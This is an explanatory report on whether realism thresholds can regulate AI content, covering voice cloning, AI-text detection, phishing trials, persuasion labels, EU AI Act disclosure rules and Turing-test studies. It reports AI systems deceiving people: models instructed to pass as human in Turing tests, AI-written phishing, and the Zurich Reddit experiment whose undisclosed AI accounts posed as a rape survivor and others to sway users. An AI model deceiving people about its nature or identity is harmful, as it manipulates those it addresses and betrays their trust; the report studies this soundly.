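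The Babylon Bee's expert replied that written misinformation is also convincing, persistent and quick to spread, so these arguments don't justify a special rule for deepfakes. This fits the experiments in which text deceived people about as well as video. The reply is less persuasive for satire, because someone who sees a written joke out of context can't mistake it for a recording.

The experts on both sides of the Hawaii case agreed that teaching people about deepfakes would help. The state's main reservation was that education would cost more than a ban, but the judge held that the government can't restrict speech just to save money. Mendez thought California should have tried fact-checking first, and cited evidence that tools such as X's Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, already work at scale. Neither judge had strong evidence that such corrections reach voters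 in time, but under American law the state has to prove that less restrictive methods would fail.

A small label required on all realistic political deepfakes would answer some of these objections, because it would leave the joke visible and wouldn't single out satirists. Mendez's criticism of the safe harbour leaves some room for such a law, but he also held that compelled statements in political speech must meet the strictest constitutional standard, so the law could easily fail too.

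Kohls had labelled his video, but the label was lost when Musk shared it. A rule aimed at satirists would have changed little unless it required a mark inside the video, which would remain when the video was reposted. Platforms could do something similar without altering the video, by labelling every copy they recognise as coming from a satire page. They can do this voluntarily, but after the ruling on AB 2655, a state that required it should expect a challenge under Section 230.

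## Does a realism threshold work for cloned voices?

The fake Kamala Harris advertisement behind the California and Minnesota cases used a cloned voice, a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice that a model can make from a short recording. A realism threshold works poorly for cloned voices because most modern synthetic speech sounds human, whether or not it copies anyone. Voice companies and lawmakers have mostly focused instead on whose voice is copied and whether that person agreed.

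### Sounding human and sounding like someone

"Realistic" can describe how human a voice sounds (naturalness) or how much it sounds like a particular person (identity match). These qualities correspond roughly to photorealism and likeness in images, and a voice can have either without the other.

| | Sounds like nobody in particular | Sounds like a particular person |
|---|---|---|
| Sounds human | The stock narrator of an audiobook | A convincing clone of someone's grandson |
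| Sounds artificial | An old satellite navigation system | A robotic but recognisable copy of a president |

A fraudster pretending to be a woman's grandson needs a voice that closely matches the grandson's, but one pretending to work for her bank only needs a voice that sounds natural, because she doesn't know what the bank's staff sound like.

An image generator can offer a cartoon instead of a photograph, but speech has no everyday equivalent. Human actors usually voice cartoon characters, so even a squeaky animated mouse's voice is a recording of a person. An impressionist's exaggerated imitation of a president is a human voice too. The closest thing to a drawing is probably a robotic monotone, which few people would choose to listen to for hours.

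A naturalness threshold would apply to audiobooks, advertising voice-overs, customer service lines and the screen readers that blind people use. It would be particularly hard on people who have lost the ability to speak. Some of them use a clone of their former voice, which they value because it is both natural and recognisable.

### Can people hear that a voice is synthetic?

Listeners used to be fairly good at detecting synthetic speech. In a 2023 study by Mai and colleagues, people who heard sentences in English and Mandarin spotted about 73% of the fakes, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026). Hearing examples beforehand helped only slightly. But the study used one speaker in each language, clips of 2 to 11 seconds, and synthesis that was already behind the best commercial products.

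Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 people. They then asked 300 listeners whether individual clips were real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones as AI-generated and 67.4% of the real voices as real.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether synthetic voices could seem more human than real ones, as some synthetic faces do. The study compared 40 human voices with 40 generic AI voices, which imitated nobody, and with clones of the same 40 humans. A different group of 50 people judged each comparison. Listeners called the generic voices human 41% of the time. They called the clones human 58% of the time, about as often as the real voices mixed with them (62%),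 but no more often.

The table compares these results with two rounds of an online listening game, with d′ worked out from each row as before.

| Synthetic speech tested | Fakes caught | Real speech accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening game, 2021 | 72.9% | 72.7% | 1.2 |
| Lavan and colleagues, generic voices | 59% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Listening game, 2026 | 71.2% | 64.1% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 60.8% | 67.4% | 0.7 |
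| Lavan and colleagues, clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |

The game results come from Müller and Choong's *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026). In the newer round, 1,768 players judged speech from 138 systems. Müller and Choong conclude that players have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing the flaws in fakes. Müller also works for the voice company Resemble AI.

The fakes probably became harder to detect between 2021 and 2026, but players' greater suspicion hid the change. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real clips. Had they been as suspicious as they were in 2026 but still as good at telling fakes from real clips as in 2021, they would have caught about 80% of the fakes. They caught 71%. The two rounds used different recordings, though, so some of the change may come from the choice of clips. Players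 in 2026 caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use.

Other experiments had less encouraging results. Participants in *As Good as a Coin Toss* correctly classified 53.7% of audio clips as real or synthetic. They did slightly better in languages they spoke (55.3%) than in foreign ones (52.3%), and accuracy on audio fell noticeably with age. In Erscoi and Kinnunen's *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026), 47 people marked the parts of a recording that they thought were synthetic, and did worse than chance when the whole recording was synthetic. They still rated qualities such as expressiveness differently for real and synthetic speech, so they seem to have heard a difference without recognising it as a sign that the speech was synthetic.

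Training may not quickly improve people's ability to tell AI speech from human speech. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) played 30 Mandarin speakers about 12 minutes of speech labelled as human or AI. The listeners' brain responses to the two kinds of speech became more distinct, but their answers barely improved. Players of the listening game, who were told after every clip whether they were right, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after fifteen.

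#### Where would the threshold go?

Lavan and colleagues' results also show how difficult naturalness is to measure. Listeners called the same 40 human recordings human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. When the researchers mixed all three kinds, listeners called the human recordings human 72% of the time, and the figure for the clones rose from 58% to 70%. A rule that applied to any voice listeners called human at least 65% of the time would therefore cover the clones in the mixed test but not when they were heard only with human recordings.

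Users can make stock AI voices sound more natural by changing the script, so these voices may not stay below a realism threshold. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote "um", "uh" and small repetitions into four scam scripts and had two stock AI voices and two human speakers perform each one. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. With only 22 listeners and four voices, the study doesn't establish how well people detect scam calls in general, but it shows that a stock voice can pass for human.

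A less natural voice isn't always less persuasive either. In Lavan and colleagues' study, listeners took the generic voices for human only half as often as the human voices, but rated them slightly more trustworthy (57.9 compared with 53.8 out of 100).

### Do clones sound like the right person?

To measure identity match, researchers play two clips and ask whether the same person is speaking. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to another 304 listeners, who didn't know that some of the voices were synthetic. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger version with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 American public figures. The table shows how often listeners answered "same person". Barrington and colleagues' figures are for the median listener, and Tang and Groh's are averages across pairs.

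| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues | Tang and Groh |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Tang and Groh's clones look much less convincing, but their listeners also failed to match many real recordings of the same speaker. Barrington and colleagues' speakers recorded their clips through the same web application, whereas Tang and Groh took theirs from different interviews and podcasts, where a speaker's mood and microphone may vary. When both clips came from a single interview, Tang and Groh's listeners answered "same person" 91% of the time. Clones should be judged against real recordings made under similar conditions, and they fell short of those recordings by 10 percentage points in one study and 17 in the other.

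A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. For 26% of the clones that Tang and Groh tested, most listeners thought the clone and the real recording came from different people. A threshold based on how natural a voice sounds would treat these clones as strictly as those that do sound like the person.

Listeners can also recognise a voice without being deceived. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), participants often recognised a character's familiar voice and compared the character with the original person. If an animated fox speaks with a famous actor's cloned voice, nobody will mistake the fox for the actor, but the actor may still object to the voice being used without permission.

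### Why a poor clone can be good enough for fraud

The listeners in these experiments were concentrating on the voice, and most of them heard clean audio. Phone calls have poorer sound, which helps the fraudster. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes a test that imitates landlines and older mobile networks by keeping only frequencies between 300 and 3,400 hertz and then compressing what remains. This removes any sounds above that range that might give a clone away. A bad line also gives the caller an excuse for sounding odd.

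Automatic detectors also become much less reliable when call compression and lost packets of data degrade the audio, according to *Benchmarking Audio Deepfake Detection Robustness in Real-world Communication Scenarios* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2025). How much a phone line affects human listeners is less certain, since the experiments above didn't test it.

Short messages also help the fraudster. Barrington and colleagues' clips averaged about five seconds, and listeners judged the longer ones more accurately. In a small follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, but the unscripted clips tended to be longer, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. The researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. This may expose a synthetic voice, but the caller's false identity may still go unnoticed,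 since longer clips in the matching task made people more likely to answer "same person". That analysis combined real and cloned pairs.

Urgency makes people less likely to ask those questions. A grandmother who hears that her grandson is in a police cell may send the money before she has considered whether it sounds like him. Crying or whispering would also explain an imperfect match. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people went along with scam calls even as they expressed suspicion, so a fraudster doesn't need a clone that would pass a careful listening test. A fraudster who phones a thousand grandparents can still profit if nearly all hang up.

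### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a phone call in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. Barrington and colleagues report that he paid a magician $150 to make the 40-second recording, and that the magician used ElevenLabs, which offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

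The recording had most of the advantages described above. It was short and scripted, it arrived by phone, and voters couldn't question it. It also imitated one of the most familiar voices in the country, so a company could have blocked it without measuring how natural it sounded.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the origin of the calls, which displayed a local Democrat's number, not for imitating Biden. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million. New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. He argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party hadn't approved it, and that the message never used Biden's name. Laws that require a false claim of identity can be hard to apply to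 cloned voices, because a voice can identify someone without any explicit claim about who is speaking.

Less than three weeks after the calls, the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers AI voices. The Act already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers need the recipient's consent to make such calls, except in emergencies and a few other cases.

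This rule doesn't depend on realism. Calls that use a robotic voice require the same consent as calls that use a flawless clone or a recording of a real person, so the Act would still have applied if Kramer had hired an impressionist to record the message. Federal trial courts might reject the ruling, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that they don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act. The ruling also covers only phone calls, not fake recordings posted online.

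### What voice companies do instead

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could imitate a speaker from 15 seconds of audio. OpenAI gave it to only a small group of partners, and a year later it still hadn't released it to the public. One partner, a hospital group, used it to recreate the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech because of a brain tumour. The sample came from a video she had recorded for a school project.

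OpenAI restricted the ability to copy a voice of the user's choice, not realistic speech in general, although holding back a whole model because its clones are too good may look like a realism rule. It was already using the same model, Voice Engine, to produce ChatGPT's preset voices, which also sounded natural and were available to millions of people.

**Consent checks.** OpenAI required its partners to get the speaker's explicit consent, and proposed that any wide release verify that speakers were knowingly adding their own voices. A service can do this by asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud and comparing the recording with the sample. Many services have asked for much less. Of the six cloning products Consumer Reports assessed in March 2025, four relied on customers to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice.

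Cloning a voice may require little from the speaker. Lavan and colleagues made their clones from an existing database of recordings, and Tang and Groh cloned the voices of their 100 public figures from YouTube clips using a commercial service, Cartesia. They had approval from a research ethics board, but a fraudster could use the same clips.

A strict fraud check would exclude people who have already lost the ability to speak, because they can't read out a new sentence. They are among those who benefit most from voice cloning, so the service needs another way to approve them, perhaps through a doctor or relative.

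**Preset voices.** A company can avoid having to check consent by hiring actors and letting users choose only from their voices. Even then, an actor may sound like someone else. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI replied that it had recorded a different actress speaking in her natural voice. Tang and Groh's listeners mistook two different people for the same person 26% of the time, so disputes like this are hard to avoid.

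OpenAI proposed a list of prominent people whose voices nobody could copy, and ElevenLabs blocked the voices of some American and British election candidates in 2024. Such a list depends on software that can judge whether two voices sound alike. The best of the eleven speech models that Tang and Groh tested agreed with the majority of listeners on 79% of pairs. It would therefore make many mistakes, both missing copies of listed voices and blocking ordinary customers who happen to sound like a president. The list also wouldn't protect people who aren't famous, such as a grandson whose voice is cloned.

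OpenAI's partners had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. In a recording, a short announcement at the start can do this however natural the voice sounds, but like a visible label, it is easy to leave out or trim off. It would also be tiresome for a patient who uses a clone to order coffee. The EU has a separate duty for AI systems that talk to people live. Barrington and colleagues suggest adding watermarks that software can detect but listeners can't hear, though they warn that scammers would move to services that don't add watermarks.

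These safeguards work best when a service knows whose voice it is copying. They offer little protection when someone uses a stock voice to pose as the tax office, because the deception is in the words.

### Who owns a voice?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect in July 2024, added voices to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It covers a sound that is "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether the voice is real or simulated, so a copy doesn't have to sound human to be covered. The Act can also make companies liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. It exempts uses that the First Amendment protects.

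The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that would create a similar right nationally, does include a realism test. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic" computer-generated representation that is "readily identifiable" as someone's voice or visual likeness.

| Rule | Must it sound human? | Must it sound like a particular person? | What makes it unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
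| FCC ruling | No | No | Calling without the required consent |
| ELVIS Act | No | Yes | Using the voice without permission |
| NO FAKES Act | Yes, "highly realistic" | Yes | Distributing the replica without permission |

The difference would matter for a robotic but recognisable copy of a singer's voice. Tennessee's law could cover it, while a defendant under the NO FAKES Act would argue that it wasn't realistic enough. That argument is especially hard to judge in music, because many genuine pop vocals sound artificial after heavy processing. A court would have to decide whether "highly realistic" means close to a human voice or close to the singer's recordings.

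This realism test protects obvious jokes, as the one in the TAKE IT DOWN Act does. But nearly every modern clone would be realistic enough to meet it, so most disputes would probably be about identity, permission and the bill's exceptions for protected speech. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, platforms could also be liable for hosting a replica they knew was unauthorised. Users would have a way to contest removals.

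The bill has come closer to passing than its predecessors but is stuck in the Senate. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists a discussion draft in 2023 and earlier bills in 2024 and 2025. The newest version appeared in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Blackburn tried to pass it on the Senate floor on September 30, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it. Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before early January.

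While the bill is delayed, states can choose their own tests. But the bill would override future state laws on digital replicas, so a state that wanted to follow Tennessee and protect recognisable voices without a realism test might have to act before Congress does.

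## Does a realism threshold work for text?

A photograph of a senator in handcuffs looks like a record of an arrest, whereas the sentence "Police arrested the senator this morning" is only a claim that one happened. The sentence reads the same whether it is true or false, and whether a reporter, a liar or a chatbot wrote it, so readers have to decide whether to trust its apparent source.

Language models have written fluent prose for years, so their text can't become much more realistic in the way that images have. A fake bank notice in verse would fool nobody, but chatbots can't be limited to such stylised forms because people need ordinary prose for tasks like writing letters. A realism threshold for text would have to measure something other than fluency. It could measure whether the text passes as human-written, sounds like a particular author, or looks like a document people trust, such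 as a bank notice or a court filing.

### Can readers tell that AI wrote something?

Most readers can't tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to recognise AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises a study in which 63 university lecturers did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI-written academic text, and another in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows couldn't tell which applicants' personal statements came from AI.

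*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about news, but it is weak evidence. About 98% of the news fragments came from AI models, which left few human ones for comparison. The reported numbers are also inconsistent, since 1,054 participants who each judged at least five fragments would have made more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318.

People who often write with language models can be much better than others at recognizing AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), nine people judged whether short non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Half came from American publications, and an AI model wrote the other half from the same headlines. Four of the nine rarely or never wrote with language models, and they did about as well as chance. The other five often used them for work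 such as editing and copywriting, and were right about nearly every article. On a larger set of 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

The frequent users knew which words the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". The others treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and were almost as confident in their answers as the frequent users were.

Five people are too few to show how well frequent users do in general, especially since the researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had scored almost perfectly. One of the five caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those from the newer o1-pro, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human.

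The best AI models now detect AI-generated text better than most people do. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human-written texts.

| Who judged | AI text caught | Human text accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people who rarely or never write with AI | 56.7% | about 48% | 0.1 |
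| 63 university lecturers | 57% | 64% | 0.5 |
| Five people who often write with AI | 92.7% | 96.7% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 99.99% | 5.6 |

A threshold based on passing as human would depend almost entirely on who judges the text. Ordinary readers mistake nearly all AI prose for human writing, so under their judgment strict safeguards would apply to almost everything, including harmless text such as thank-you notes. If Gemini were the judge, the safeguards would apply to almost nothing, because it recognizes nearly all AI prose. In both cases, the threshold would fail to separate dangerous text from harmless text.

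Many texts also have mixed authorship. In a smaller test by Desai and colleagues, the best model recognised AI prose only 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas. AI had changed only about 2% of the words in some of these texts, and it isn't obvious that a rule should count such texts as AI-written.

Detectors' mistakes can harm writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment on 91 English essays that non-native speakers wrote without AI. Of these, 89 were flagged as AI-generated by at least one of seven detectors. Revising the essays with AI made the detectors more likely to classify them as human-written.

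### Sounding like a particular author

Style is the closest thing text has to a likeness, and AI models can imitate it well. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers compared AI imitations of 30 authors with imitations by expert human writers, and preferred the AI's style for 29 of them. For the other author, Tony Tulathimutte, readers chose the AI version only 18% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) found that expert readers preferred human imitations when the AI worked only from a prompt, but preferred the AI's imitations after it had been trained on the author's books.

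A threshold for stylistic imitation would restrict pastiches of famous novelists, even when nobody presents them as genuine. Novelists may have good reason to object to the competition, but that objection has little to do with deception, and copyright law doesn't protect style as such.

The same threshold would rarely catch an impersonator. An employee who receives an email from her manager probably checks the name, the address and the request, not the rhythm of the sentences. Software couldn't easily check whether the style matched the manager's either, unless the manager had published a lot. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the author of 92% of stories by writers it labelled as very familiar, but fewer than 2% of texts by people it labelled as unfamiliar.

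### Trusted formats and phishing

Imitating a trusted format takes very little skill. A fake bank notice can copy a genuine one word for word and change only the link. A lawyer drafting a court filing with AI needs it to look like a court filing, and so does someone forging one to frighten a tenant. A threshold based on format would treat the two requests alike.

Phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information, have the same problem. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate email only in the sender's intent.

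Researchers have tested AI-written phishing by sending people harmless versions and counting clicks. In an early trial, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 19% to 28% of recipients clicked on an ordinary phishing email. GPT-4's emails had a higher click rate, and emails that people wrote using persuasion guidelines had the highest.

A year later, a trial by Heiding and colleagues suggested that AI had caught up with human experts at phishing. In the trial, 12% of recipients clicked on an ordinary phishing email, 54% on one by human experts, 54% on a fully automated AI email, and 56% on an AI email that a person could correct. But the trial had only 101 participants in four groups, so chance could move either 54% figure by about 20 points. The AI also tailored each email to its recipient, while the experts sent one email to their whole group.

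Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial, with 7,741 people at a university. The trial compared generic emails with personalised ones, and human writers with AI. The table also includes two topics from *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a trial at another large organisation.

| Trial and type of email | Clicks, human-written | Clicks, AI-written |
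|---|---|---|
| *Devising and Detecting Phishing* | 69–79% | 30–44% |
| Heiding and colleagues | 54% | 54% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, timely topic | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, common topic | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Czybik and colleagues, generic | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Czybik and colleagues, personalised | 24.2% | 10.4% |

Czybik and colleagues give the last figure as 10.0%, but they divided by the number of emails sent. The table divides by the number delivered, as they did for the other groups.

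Generic emails written by humans and by AI worked about equally well, but personalising an email or choosing a timely topic made a large difference. A measure of how human the prose sounds would not capture personalisation or timeliness.

More personal detail doesn't always make a phishing email more convincing, however. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate AI-written phishing emails that used up to four levels of information about their jobs. Each extra level made an email only 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale. Details that matched someone's role and routine made an email more believable, while wrong or vague ones made people suspicious. The participants knew that the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study can't predict real clicks.

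Cost may matter more than quality. In the university trial, a researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing 100 personalised emails, which got 24 clicks. Each AI email was less convincing but cost only about three cents, and the 3,310 that the team sent got 330 clicks.

A filter that screens incoming email has more information than the model that writes the email, because it has the sender's address. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 legitimate ones. With so few legitimate emails, though, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 15%.

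### Does it matter to readers that AI wrote it?

Some text persuades people just as well when they know that AI wrote it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The argument had a label naming an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert as its author, or had no label. On average, the arguments raised support by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale.

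The AI label changed this effect by only 0.1 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 2.0). Most participants believed the label they saw, so disbelief can't explain the result. The label's wording might explain it, since "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy. The researchers also chose topics on which few people had strong opinions, and corrected factual errors in the arguments. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

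*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found something similar in live conversations. Using the EU's label to tell people they were talking to an AI made little or no difference to how much it persuaded them, but telling them it was trying to persuade them reduced its influence.

Labels have had more effect on other kinds of content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt headlines with this label even when they are true or written by humans. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly offset this. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI images reduced belief in the claims the images illustrated by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

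These results may differ because readers can judge an argument's reasons for themselves, whoever wrote it. They have to take something on trust with a headline or a photograph, so its origin matters more. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly. If it is right, labels will protect people better from false reports than from misleading arguments.

### The EU's rule for published text

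Under the EU's AI Act, text can't be a deep fake, however convincing it is, because the definition covers only images, audio and video. Since August 2026, a separate rule has required professional users to label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's guidelines explain what this means:

- **Published:** A fairly large and open-ended group of unrelated people can read the text. Private correspondence and internal company documents don't count.
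- **Informing the public:** The text aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts.
- **Public interest:** The subject matters to society at large, as politics, public services, health and consumer safety do.

Publishers don't need to label text if a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has exercised real control over it. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling.

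One of the guidelines' examples is an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision. If the newspaper's website posts the summary automatically, the summary needs a label, even though a person wrote the original article. If an editor checks the summary and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, it doesn't need a label. If AI then substantially rewrites the approved version, the new version needs one. But if a reader asks a chatbot for the same summary, nobody has published it, so the rule doesn't apply.

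Another example is an AI-written storm warning on a weather service's social media page. The service must label it unless someone with relevant knowledge approves it first and the service takes responsibility for it. A label could do harm, because people who doubt labelled headlines might also doubt a true warning that is labelled and stay at a campsite beside a river. But the exemption gives the service a good reason to have someone check the warning, which matters because a false one could send people onto dangerous roads.

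A text could read the same before and after review, so a rule based on how realistic it seems would treat the checked and unchecked versions the same. Such a rule would also cover fantasy novels and most product descriptions, which the EU leaves out, while exempting a false warning that was clumsily written.

The EU's rule doesn't cover phishing, since an email to one employee is private correspondence. This matters little, because fraudsters wouldn't label their emails anyway. A more serious weakness is that readers can't tell whether anyone reviewed a text. A partisan website could name an editor, claim that the editor checks everything, and publish false stories without labels. The Commission says the name and contact details of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, which at least gives people someone to hold to account.

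As with deep fakes, the duty to label falls on the publisher, since a model can't know whether an editor will check its summary.

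## Does a realism threshold work for AI agents that deal with people?

An AI agent is a system that acts for someone, such as by sending messages, booking a table or buying shoes. A fake bank notice has to convince its reader as written, but an agent can answer questions and adapt to the replies, so its realism depends on the whole exchange.

People can mistake an agent for a human, or for somebody's authorised representative. A hotel clerk may know that she is talking to software and still wrongly believe that a guest sent it to cancel his room. A safeguard based on how human the agent seems would not prevent her mistake.

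### Can people tell a chatbot from a person?

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each participant exchanged typed messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, for up to five minutes, and then chose which was human. The table shows how often participants chose the AI as the human across 1,023 games. Guessing would give 50%.

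| AI system | Chosen as the human by undergraduates | Chosen as the human by online workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69.2% | 75.5% |
| LLaMa 3.1 with a persona | 45.4% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 27.7% | 42.1% |
| LLaMa 3.1 without a persona | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18.3% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 16.7% | 25.4% |

All the language models were instructed to convince the participant that they were human. The persona instructions also told them to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. Participants chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time overall when it had the persona instructions. When it didn't, they chose it 36% of the time, which was not significantly more often than they chose ELIZA.

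A regulator who tested GPT-4.5 with plain instructions would have put it in roughly the same class as a program from the 1960s, but anyone with a better prompt could quickly have moved it out of that class. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, thinks the models can appear human but are less able to work out how.

Seeming human is also different from being capable. Some participants chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI. Participants who chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something were right more often than most, so a model may need to appear less knowledgeable to pass as human.

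Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently predicted accuracy in these conversations, even though people who often write with ChatGPT were very good at recognising AI-written articles. One likely reason for the difference is that messages of at most 300 characters, written in slang, leave little room for the stock phrases that give AI articles away. Participants did best when they said something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, which few people would try on a customer.

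Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study in which 205 online workers had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Participants chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time and chose LLaMa over the real person 56% of the time. They chose ELIZA only 17% of the time, so they were evidently paying attention.

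These participants knew that one of the two was a machine and had a real person to compare it with. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has neither advantage. But the models only had to chat, and an agent that has to complete a task may show that it is a machine in other ways, for example by replying to a long contract within seconds.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that AI had written them. Some comments claimed personal experience, such as that of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the recipient's age,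 gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

Users of the forum give a "delta" to comments that change their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had raised concerns that the accounts were AI. The comparison with humans is loose, because the researchers compared carefully prompted comments with whatever ordinary users had written. Users may also have raised no concerns because they weren't looking for bots on a forum that bans undisclosed AI.

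The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, and the reaction was furious. None of the users had agreed to take part, though the researchers had told the models that they had. The researchers replied that their research question was important, that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment, and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. Reddit's chief lawyer called the project "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

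Most of the anger was about consent and invented identities, not the quality of the prose. Readers give extra weight to a rape survivor's account because they think the writer has lived through it. A comment that falsely claimed to be from a survivor would have been just as dishonest if it had been clumsily written or if a human researcher had made it up.

### The EU requires disclosure unless the AI is obvious

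Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply chatbots, agents and other interactive AI systems to design them so that people are told they are dealing with AI. This duty falls on the supplier, unlike the duty to label a deep fake. It doesn't apply if the AI is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person.

The European Commission says in its guidelines that this exception should apply only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI. It isn't enough that people know chatbots exist. A human-sounding voice or a human profile picture makes the AI less obvious, while a robotic voice or visible machinery makes it more obvious. If the system's likely users include children, older people or others who may find it harder to recognise an AI, the supplier can't rely on the exception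 where the AI is less obvious to them.

| Exempt because the AI is obvious | Must disclose |
|---|---|
| A coding chatbot available only to professional developers | A helpdesk chatbot on a public website |
| Characters in a single-player game that no other person can join | Lifelike avatars in virtual reality |
| AI in a home appliance that only helps to operate it | A robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal |

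The coding chatbot may write exactly as a human colleague would, but it is exempt because developers have no reason to expect a person. Whether a chatbot is obviously an AI therefore depends on the setting as well as on its realism.

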